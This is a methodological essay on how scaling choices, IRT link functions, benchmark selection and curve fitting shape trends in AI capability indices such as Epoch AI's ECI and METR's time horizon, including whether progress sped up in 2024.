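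Using many benchmarks reduces the problem, because a model near the top of one benchmark's curve is usually near the middle of another's. This works best when new benchmarks are released at a steady rate. If many are released at once, leading models move together from the upper ends of the old curves to the lower ends of the new ones, and an error in the curves' shape at either end can look like a change in the speed of progress.

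Faulty questions are one likely cause of such errors. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%. Models 1, 2 and 3 units above the benchmark's difficulty would then score about 66%, 79% and 86%. The standard formula, in which scores approach 100%, would give 0.69 and 0.45 units for the two one-unit gains between these models.

Bolt, Deng and Lee (2014), in *IRT Model Misspecification and Measurement of Growth in Vertical Scaling*, showed that in school tests, seemingly negligible errors in the curve's shape can significantly distort the scale if they are systematic. *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) describes how fitting a symmetric curve to asymmetric data can distort the ability scale.

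*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) is the most detailed critique of the ECI's scale, but it treats the choice of link function as a fairly minor issue. Lewis points out that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so most charts would look similar on either scale. This supports the overall picture, but correlation is a poor test for a bend in a trend, because a line whose slope doubles halfway along still has a correlation of 0.99 with a straight line.

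The Bayesian version gives more weight than least squares to scores near 0% and 100%, because it assumes that random errors are smaller there. A score of 95% has about 19% as much influence on a model's estimated capability as a score of 50% on the same test, compared with about 4% under least squares. This uses more of the information in nearly saturated tests, but it also relies more on the ends of the curve, where its shape is least certain.

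### When discrimination changes over time

Suppose models X, Y and Z come out a year apart with true capabilities of 0, 1 and 2. X and Y take an older benchmark with a discrimination of 1 and score 38% and 62%. Y and Z take a newer one with a discrimination of 2 and score 27% and 73%. The log-odds differ by 1 on the older benchmark and by 2 on the newer one. Dividing each difference by the benchmark's correct discrimination gives a capability gap of 1 in both cases, but an incorrect discrimination would give the wrong gap.

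| Assumed discrimination (older, newer) | Gap X to Y | Gap Y to Z | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 and 2 (older one too low) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 (difference ignored) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 and 1.8 (difference too small) | 0.83 | 1.11 | 1.3 |

Underestimating the discrimination of older benchmarks relative to newer ones therefore exaggerates early progress and creates a false slowdown. A false acceleration needs the opposite error, in which the fit makes the newer benchmarks look less sharp, compared with the older ones, than they really are. In general:

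measured slope ratio = true slope ratio × (true ratio of new to old discrimination / assumed ratio)

In the first row, the newer benchmark is twice as sharp, but the measured trend stays straight because the formula accounts for the difference. This matters for the argument about 2024 because it shows that sharper new tests do not bend the ECI trend by themselves.

Estimating the ratio of an old test's discrimination to a new one's requires models with mid-range scores on both. If two such models differ by 0.5 in log-odds on the old test and by 1 on the new one, the new test has twice the discrimination. Such models are scarce, since a model with a mid-range score on a hard new benchmark is often near the top of the old ones. Ho and colleagues describe a related problem with the newest benchmarks, on which most models still score near zero. They think the method probably overestimates the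 difficulty of these tests, which could inflate the capability scores of the first models to do well on them.

### Lewis's argument about 2024

Lewis's explanation for the 2024 acceleration starts with benchmark designers, who want tests that separate the current and next generation of leading models. Benchmarks and models therefore develop together. In principle, if progress were stalling but each new benchmark magnified smaller differences, the scores alone might look the same as under steady progress.

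The ECI formula can distinguish these cases, but Lewis objects that this depends on the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. He doubts that, on every benchmark, going from 22% to 37% takes the same increase in capability as going from 88% to 95%. Without that assumption, the data can be used to rank the models but not to measure how far apart they are.

In 2024, many new benchmarks appeared, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at about the same time as reasoning models, which are especially good at such tasks. In Lewis's account, this turned the index's single axis towards the new models' strengths. This turn would then appear in the fit partly as higher capability and partly as higher discrimination in the new benchmarks.

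Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about 2 times without regularisation. He also uses WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination, as a rough control, and it shows no acceleration. In Epoch AI's mathematics index, the only test from before 2024 has 30–40% lower discrimination than the others, and Lewis thinks the bend there may be smaller than in the full ECI. He adds that he may be seeing what he would like to see.

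### Testing the argument

The example with X, Y and Z shows that the higher discrimination of new benchmarks isn't enough for Lewis's account to work. The account requires either that the fitted discriminations are wrong or that the benchmarks have come to measure different skills.

Regularisation could cause the first kind of error and make the speed-up look larger than it is. It reduces the estimated sharpness of new benchmarks relative to old ones from about 2 times to about 1.5. If 2 is correct, then by the formula above, the index multiplies the slope ratio by 2/1.5, inflating it by about a third. The speed-up of 1.95 times in the 2025 paper would then fall to about 1.5. For the true rate to have stayed constant, the new benchmarks would have to be 2.9 times as sharp as the old ones, well above either of his estimates.

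This calculation is rough because it applies an average across benchmarks to a joint fit, and because Lewis's figures and the 1.95 come from different datasets. A refit without regularisation would also change the estimated capabilities and difficulties. And 2 may be too high, because an unregularised fit can give a benchmark with few results a very high discrimination by chance. Still, it suggests that regularisation could explain a good part of the bend but probably not all of it.

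The Bayesian version may have reduced this error, though Epoch AI notes that capability, difficulty and discrimination are strongly correlated in the new fit. Different combinations of the three therefore explain the scores almost equally well.

Lewis's two comparisons give his account less support than they seem to. Discrimination is constant within a single benchmark, so its level does not affect the slope ratio. WeirdML's straight line therefore fits his account only because no other test joins the series, and WeirdML's short history before reasoning models explains the missing bend just as well. In the mathematics index, one test has 30–40% lower discrimination than the newer ones, which means theirs is 1.4 to 1.7 times as high. The difference is about the same in the full index, so his account gives no clear reason to expect a smaller bend in the mathematics index.

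A shift in the skills that the benchmarks test is harder to rule out as a cause of apparent acceleration. Suppose models' knowledge improves by 1 unit a year and their reasoning by 3. If the benchmarks that separate earlier models give reasoning a quarter of the weight, the index rises by 1.5 units a year. If those that separate later models give it three-quarters, the index rises by 2.5. The index appears to speed up by two-thirds even though both skills improved at a constant rate, and correct estimates of discrimination would not remove the effect.

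A shift in the skills that tests measure can also exaggerate a real change. Suppose reasoning improves by 1 unit a year at first and by 3 later, while knowledge improves by 1 throughout. An index with equal, fixed weights would show the rate of improvement doubling. If the weights shifted as before, the later rate would be 2.5 times the earlier rate. Part of that increase comes from the change of tests, but reasoning did start improving faster.

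Ho and colleagues recognise that one number can't fully describe a model. On software engineering tasks, for example, the formula's predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They cite Greg Burnham's analysis of largely the same data, which found a second pattern that separates models strong in coding from those strong in vision and mathematics. This pattern gives Lewis's account little direct support because it differs from the shift he proposes: both coding and mathematics feature heavily in the newer tests. However, such an analysis could miss a change in skills if few models have scores on both old and new tests.

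A shift towards reasoning should affect mathematics and software engineering differently, but Epoch AI's separate indices for the two fields can't show long-run differences in their speed of progress. Both indices use the difficulties and discriminations from the general index, which scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace. Epoch AI warns users not to compare long-term trends between the two indices.

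Collecting the missing scores would test this more directly. If the index has shifted from measuring knowledge toward measuring reasoning, recent reasoning models should do worse on older knowledge tests than their ECI predicts, and older models should do worse than predicted on the newer reasoning tests. If both groups score about as predicted, a real acceleration becomes the better explanation.

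### Epoch AI's position

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope means progress has sped up or slowed down. The *FAQ* also cautions that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

If the formula holds, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI, wherever the model starts on the scale. But two 10-point gains from different starting points aren't necessarily equally impressive in any wider sense. When Ho and colleagues included older data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came to about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to about 1, though many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later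 improvement less noticeable, or that the estimates for early models may be wrong.

Epoch AI acknowledges that each refit can also revise old scores. Because the scale is anchored to two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, some of these revisions stretch the whole scale. For example, if a refit moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's raw score 10% closer to GPT-5's and changed no other raw score, a model at 166 would move to about 168. The slope ratio would stay the same. But a refit that changes the estimated discrimination of older benchmarks can move early models relative to later ones. This can add or remove a bend in the trend during a period for which no one has run a new test.

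### How school testing handled the same problem

Schools face a similar difficulty in measuring how much pupils learn from one grade to the next, because each grade takes a different test. Vertical scaling puts these tests on one scale. Briggs explains in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* that pupils in neighbouring grades answer some of the same questions, which link their tests as model B linked A and C.

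The choice of linking questions can change how much pupils seem to learn. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* used mathematics results from grades 3 to 7. Growth from grade to grade appeared much larger when the linking questions came from the upper grade's test than from the lower grade's, and a mixture gave results in between.

One likely reason is that the upper grade's questions cover material that only the older pupils have studied. Suppose 30% of third-graders and 60% of fourth-graders answer the fourth-grade questions correctly, while 70% and 80% answer the third-grade questions correctly. The gap between the grades is then 1.25 in log-odds on the fourth-grade questions and 0.54 on the third-grade questions. Newer AI benchmarks could have a similar effect, since they test skills that developers have recently worked to improve. An index that measures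 recent models mainly on such tests could show faster growth than one that relies on older tests.

Liao, Bolt and Kim describe a counterpart to Lewis's turning axis in *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*. They explain that harder questions often require a different mix of skills from easier ones. A single scale fitted to all the questions can then follow a curved path through those skills, so that a one-point gain near the top represents a different kind of improvement from a one-point gain near the bottom.

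Vertical scales can still be useful, and the 2024 acceleration in the ECI may be real, but a trend needs to be checked against other reasonable ways of linking the tests. In *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, Briggs and Weeks (2009) made such a comparison for school results and noted that most models of pupils' growth take the vertical scale for granted.

Some newer AI indices set stricter rules for the link. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which adjusts the prices of AI services for quality, also estimates capability with an IRT method. It uses only benchmarks that have at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and still clearly separate the models released after that date. This guards against relying on saturated tests or on tests with scores only for new models. It protects less against a change in the skills tested, because a benchmark can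 have plenty of scores from both periods and still favour the kind of reasoning that newer models excel at.

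## Logarithmic and other transformed scales

Even with well-chosen tests and good estimates of their difficulty, the choice of scale can determine whether progress appears to accelerate. Models can rank in the same order whether they are measured in percentages, log-odds, ECI points or hours of human work, while the trend is straight on one scale and curved on another.

Calculus gives the exact rule. Let f(t) be a series over time and g the function that converts it to another scale. One prime mark means a rate of change, and two mean how fast that rate changes.

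acceleration on the new scale = g″(f) × (f′)² + g′(f) × f″

The first term comes from the curvature of the conversion and grows with the square of the speed of progress. The second carries over any acceleration in the original series. Epoch AI converted its original capability units into ECI points by changing the zero and the unit, so g″ is zero and the conversion adds no bend. An exponential conversion curves upwards, so steady growth on the old scale becomes acceleration on the new one.

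The conversion can also turn a slowdown into a speed-up. Suppose capability in four successive years is 0, 1, 1.8 and 2.4, so the yearly gains shrink from 1 to 0.8 to 0.6. Raising e to each capability value gives 1, 2.7, 6.0 and 11.0, and the yearly gains grow from 1.7 to 3.3 to 5.0. The order of the four values is the same on both scales.

A sharp kink is more robust to a change of scale. The series has the same value just before and just after the breakpoint, so the transformation's derivative, g′, is the same on both sides and cancels out of the slope ratio. But analysts estimate slopes by fitting lines over months or years, during which g′ changes, so it no longer cancels exactly. For example, a quantity that doubles every year, going 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, rises by 1.5 a year over the first two years and by 6 a year over the next two. Fitting one line to each half gives a slope ratio of 4,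 even though the doubling is steady.

### Converting capability into hours

Ho and colleagues provide a real conversion of this kind. To make their capability units easier to interpret, they matched them to METR's time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. They fitted the formula on about 60% of the models in METR's data and checked it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85:

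horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The horizon is in minutes. GPT-4's capability score of 1.60 gives a horizon of just under 4 minutes. GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives about 3 hours, somewhat above METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes. The table starts from GPT-4's score and adds 0.55 units a year, the paper's estimate of how fast the frontier advances.

| Year | Capability | Gain | Horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
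| 0 | 1.60 | | 3.8 minutes | |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 28 hours | 24 hours |

Capability rises linearly, while the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, every year. That is a doubling time of about 4 months, although the paper's main text gives around 5.

With this formula, a chart in hours can hide a severe slowdown. By the rule above, the curve in hours keeps steepening unless the yearly growth in capability falls by more than 3.69 × 0.55², or 1.1 units, per year. At that rate, growth of 0.55 units a year would reach zero in six months.

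A linear axis in hours also makes recent gains look enormous. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. In hours, that gain is larger than all previous progress combined. On a log axis it is 1.3 doublings, compared with more than 6 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Hours are a fair measure of how long a task a model can handle, but it's hard to believe that AI improved more in those ten weeks than in its whole previous history.

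The logarithm of human time is also only one possible scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data, rather than assumed, how a task's difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in log time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

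A flat stretch like this can create a burst of apparent progress. Suppose each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except that the whole stretch from 2 to 30 minutes adds only one. If models improved by one unit a year, their horizon would double every year except the year they crossed that stretch, when it would grow 15-fold.

Frontier models crossed this flat stretch around the time of the disputed 2024 speed-up. *How to game the METR plot* gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The flat stretch may have exaggerated growth in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't explain why growth stayed fast afterwards, because it would cause only a temporary burst. Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling about every 4 months on tasks well past 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian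 don't dispute the exponential trend.

### Straight lines on log charts

A straight line on a log chart means growth by a constant percentage, but over a short span many other curves look straight too. Suppose a horizon grows by one hour a year, from 1 hour to 5. Halfway through, the true value is 3 hours, while a straight line between the endpoints on a log chart passes through 2.2, which is lower by a factor of 1.3. In January, METR (2026) wrote that its error bars had historically been a factor of about 2 in each direction. With errors that large, a handful of models could not distinguish this linear growth from exponential growth.

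The early part of an S-curve is harder still to recognise. If the horizon h follows a logistic curve with ceiling L, its percentage growth rate is

k × (1 − h/L)

where k is the initial rate. A doubling time that starts at 4 months has lengthened only to 4.4 months by the time the horizon is a tenth of the way to its ceiling. At half the ceiling it is 8 months. METR gives a related reason for not fitting a logistic trend to its data: with only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

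An advantage of log charts is that proportional errors don't change the slope. If every human completion time were too long by the same factor, the whole line would move up in parallel. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. He could not test for errors that vary with task length. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, for example, the doubling time would be wrong.

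### Fitting on logs and converting back

A least-squares fit to horizons in raw hours minimises squared errors in hours, while a fit to their logarithms minimises, roughly, squared percentage errors. If a fit is off by 10% for both a model with a 10-hour horizon and a model with a 6-minute one, the two errors count equally on the log scale. In raw hours, the first error is 100 times as large, so it counts 10,000 times as much after squaring. A raw fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, which also have the least certain horizons. A log fit weights models from 2019 and 2026 equally, so it can miss a recent change that a raw fit would pick up.

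A forecast made on logs also changes meaning when the analyst converts it back. If the errors are symmetric on the log scale, the converted line gives the median outcome. The mean is higher, because an outcome twice the forecast is further away in hours than an outcome half of it. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ on the log scale:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Those figures are nearly symmetric on a log scale and roughly fit a lognormal distribution with a σ of about 0.58 and a mean of about 28 hours.

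Averaging forecasts can create acceleration that none of them contains. Suppose horizons will double either every 4 months or every 8 months, with equal probability. After two years they will have grown either 64-fold or 8-fold, for a mean of 36-fold, or 5.2 doublings. After four years they will have grown either 4,096-fold or 64-fold, for a mean of 2,080-fold, or 11 doublings. The mean gains 5.9 doublings in the second two years, up from 5.2 in the first two, because the faster scenario accounts for a growing share of it. Averaging the logs instead gives a gain of 4.5 doublings in each period.

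### Log-odds near the ceiling

Converting percentages to log-odds undoes the flattening of an S-curve, but it stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 units, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

The log-odds scale also stretches random error. On a test with 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for a score of 50% and 1 point for a score of 98%. In log-odds, the errors are 0.14 and 0.51. A saturated test that looks stable on a percentage chart can therefore be the noisiest series on a log-odds chart, and two lucky answers can raise a model's score from 98% to 99%.

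A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to adjust it. One common fix adds half a question to both the right and the wrong answers. On the 200-question test, the step from 99% to 100% is then 1.6 units. Adding a tenth of a question instead makes it 3.1, so a choice that few readers will notice nearly doubles the last jump on the chart. Fitting a statistical model to the counts of right and wrong answers avoids the adjustment and gives noisy scores less weight, but it still relies on the assumed curve at the ends of the scale.

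Time horizons also depend on these ends, because METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so each failure there adds a large penalty. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the curve assigned to the actual outcome, so a failure adds 0.7 if the predicted chance of success was 50% and 6.9 if it was 99.9%. These failures flatten the whole curve, because a flatter curve reduces the penalty.

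In March, METR (2026) edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Using other reasonable curves also changed recent models' horizons by up to 35%, mostly downwards. A 35% reduction is about 4 hours for Opus 4.6. On a log axis, it is 0.6 of a doubling, or two and a half months of progress at a 4-month doubling time. A change of that size would matter a lot to a claim about one model but have little effect on the long-run slope.

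### All-or-nothing scoring

Some scales are already transformed before the data are analyzed. Many benchmarks, for example, give credit only for a completely correct result. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the expected score is p²⁰.

| Success per step | Score on a 20-step task | Task length with a 50% score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3.1 steps |
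| 90% | 12% | 6.6 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 13.5 steps |
| 97.5% | 60% | 27.4 steps |

Each row halves the error rate. Success per step rises by shrinking amounts, the 20-step score stays nearly flat and then jumps, and the length of task that models complete half the time doubles. The same improvement could be read as diminishing returns from the first column or exponential growth from the third. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites work by Sinha and colleagues that shows how shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can compound in this way. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide to how they fail.

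Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this effect famous in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In the GPT-3 family, arithmetic scores jumped when only exactly right answers counted, but improved smoothly when Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many symbols a model got wrong. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they surveyed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two harsh scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing similar rules.

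Some jumps in performance came from the scoring rule, but later work showed that changing the rule doesn't remove all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss rather than size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance level until the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a 2024 follow-up by Schaeffer and colleagues, found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they also depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option.

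Partial credit isn't automatically the more accurate measure. Someone who needs the product of two numbers gets little use from an answer with four of its five digits correct. The abrupt curve describes how useful the model is to that person, though the smooth curve is better for predicting the rise in usefulness.

### Exponential or sigmoid?

Researchers now test these choices mainly on time horizons. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so its trend is exponential in hours. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to the raw horizons of 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, and they argued that progress might soon level off.

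Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured both errors on raw horizons, and they had fitted the sigmoid to minimise that error, while METR had fitted its exponential to minimise error in log horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the same data they fitted it to. They present levelling off as a plausible alternative and don't rule out continued exponential growth.

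Later models provide a better test, because a logistic curve's ceiling is exactly twice its value at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's measurements from that summer: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. If the fitted curve passed near o3 and Grok 4, its ceiling was between 3 and 4 hours. GPT-5's figure comes from two months after the inflection, and even doubling that gives only 4 hours 34 minutes.

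Opus 4.5's estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was just above the sigmoid's ceiling, but the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so it didn't settle whether the ceiling had been passed. The estimate for Opus 4.6 did settle this. METR first published one on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, and on 3 March corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The corrected estimate was 12 hours, and Cotra gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, all of it above the ceiling. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, still too high for the sigmoid. The version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, nevertheless kept the claim that the inflection point had passed.

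Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a new technology can keep the line on a log plot rising while an older one levels off. On this view, exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so the Opus 4.6 result could not have refuted it.

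By the time the two forecasts diverged, METR's tasks had become too easy for frontier models. In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while models did less well at tasks that require judgement. This is evidence against a general plateau in mid-2026, at least for work that a computer can check.

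The failure of one sigmoid doesn't show that growth is exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, fitted four curve shapes to ability over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. The four shapes' scores for predicting unseen data differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them, but their forecasts differ by years. The forecasts include the date when the horizon reaches 125 years because one published forecast of fully automated coding uses that threshold.

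| Shape of ability over time | Average date of a 1-month horizon | 95% range for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

In the comments, a METR researcher objected that the main analysis left out models from before the current task set, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. The author refitted all four shapes to the longer series, and the fits were even closer together. However, the older models added a visible kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly. The reanalysis did not include a line with a breakpoint, so it provides little evidence about whether growth sped up in 2024.

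Redefining the horizon can also change the measured trend. METR defines it as the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a fixed 50%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead compares models with the reliability of METR's human testers, who also fail more often on long tasks. Under that definition, the horizon rises much more steeply, and the data give more support to a faster-than-exponential curve.

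### Test scores and outside anchors

Economists of education have had a similar argument about the test score gap between Black and white American children. Suppose one group's average rises from 20 to 50 while another's rises from 10 to 38. The gap widens from 10 points to 12, but in natural logarithms it narrows from 0.69 to 0.27. If the test only ranks students, the scores can't establish whether the gap widened or narrowed.

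Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, searched for order-preserving rescalings of reading scores. Plausible rescalings reversed the apparent growth of the gap during the first years of school in one national survey and greatly reduced it in another. Bond and Lang concluded that all of the growth from school entry through first grade probably reflected the choice of scale.

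One reply is to tie the scale to an outcome people care about for its own sake. Cunha, Heckman and Schennach (2010), in *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, anchored children's skills to adult outcomes such as completed schooling. Similarly, Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Black–White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each test score with the average education that children with that score went on to complete. After they corrected for measurement error, the Black–White gap was large from the start and did not grow.

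The time horizon is also an anchored scale, and Nguyen and Fithian compare it to a framework that ties reading ability to the difficulty of texts. For a buyer who values a task by the hours of labour it replaces, hours are the right axis, and steady doubling is acceleration. But to measure how much models have improved, human time also has to track how hard tasks are for AI. For METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, it does so only weakly, so even a precisely measured tenfold rise in that range is a poor measure of improvement.

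## How the task set shapes METR's time horizon trend

METR measures time horizons on a fixed set of tasks, so the trend it finds depends on which tasks are in the set. When METR enlarged the set in January 2026, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although the models had not changed.

### From timed attempts to a doubling time

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and times them. It averages the successful times with the geometric mean, which multiplies n times together and takes the nth root. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. The ordinary mean would be 2.5 hours, or 25% more, and METR reports a gap of about that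 size across its tasks.

METR doesn't count failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. ErnestScribbler calculated that including them would raise models' horizons by 28–47%. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, typically six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that METR fits to each model's results:

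success rate = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human time, σ is the logistic function and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. If β is 0.6 (using natural logarithms) and the horizon is 2 hours, the model should pass 70% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 30% at 8-hour tasks. Its predicted success rate is 80% for tasks of about 12 minutes.

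Many tasks are variations on one another, so METR sorts them into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval for a model's horizon, METR resamples families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time.

The final step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The doubling time is log 2 divided by the line's slope. Release dates are used only in this step, so the earlier steps don't force horizons to grow exponentially.

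Every model is tested on the same tasks, so its time horizon closely follows the share of them that it solves. According to Lewis, each additional 6 percentage points, or about 14 of the 228 tasks, roughly doubles the horizon. A small batch of tasks that happens to suit one model can therefore noticeably change its position on the chart.

### What version 1.1 changed

For version 1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

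| Period | Doubling time, version 1.0 (95% interval) | Doubling time, version 1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days (not given) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (not given) | 89 days (not given) |

METR describes growth since 2023 as 20% faster under the new version, but the doubling time is 21% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher.

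The time horizon estimates changed at both ends of the trend line. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that for a November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. Changes in measurement alone increased the distance from the original GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 from 5.7 doublings to 6.5.

METR also switched to new software for running the tests, but this had little effect. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes with the old software and 57 with the new. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which can easily happen without a strict rule for choosing tasks. The intervals for the two versions overlap, but METR cautions that they account for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two versions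 share most of their tasks. The overlap is therefore weak evidence about whether the change in slope is real.

The unchanged figure for 2019–2025 offers limited reassurance because the version 1.1 line uses old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR could not easily rerun. METR combined these with the new scores without adjustment. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% while GPT-3.5's did not change, which makes the line flatter before GPT-4 and steeper afterwards. If the three oldest models' horizons would also have fallen on the new tasks, part of that bend is an artifact. METR noted that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well.

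All these figures also predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected its fit by removing a penalty that had made every curve a little too shallow. The penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated growth. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or 0.3 of a doubling. That is small compared with the 6.5 doublings since GPT-4, but it matters more for a trend that starts in 2024.

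Drawing tasks from another field changes the level of the trend far more than its slope. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but time horizons for visual computer use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

### The flat range between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, that all the models share:

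log-odds of success = α − β × f(log t)

In this version, α is the model's ability and f is the expected difficulty of a task that takes a person time t. The curve f is a spline, which joins several smooth pieces, and the only restriction on its shape is that difficulty can't fall as tasks get longer. All 26 models share this curve, so their combined results determine where it bends. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model, but that did not predict better than its simpler formulas.

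Nguyen and Fithian's fuller statistical model also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ. It also allows for an AI model's repeated attempts at a task tending to end the same way. When an AI model attempted a task several times, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

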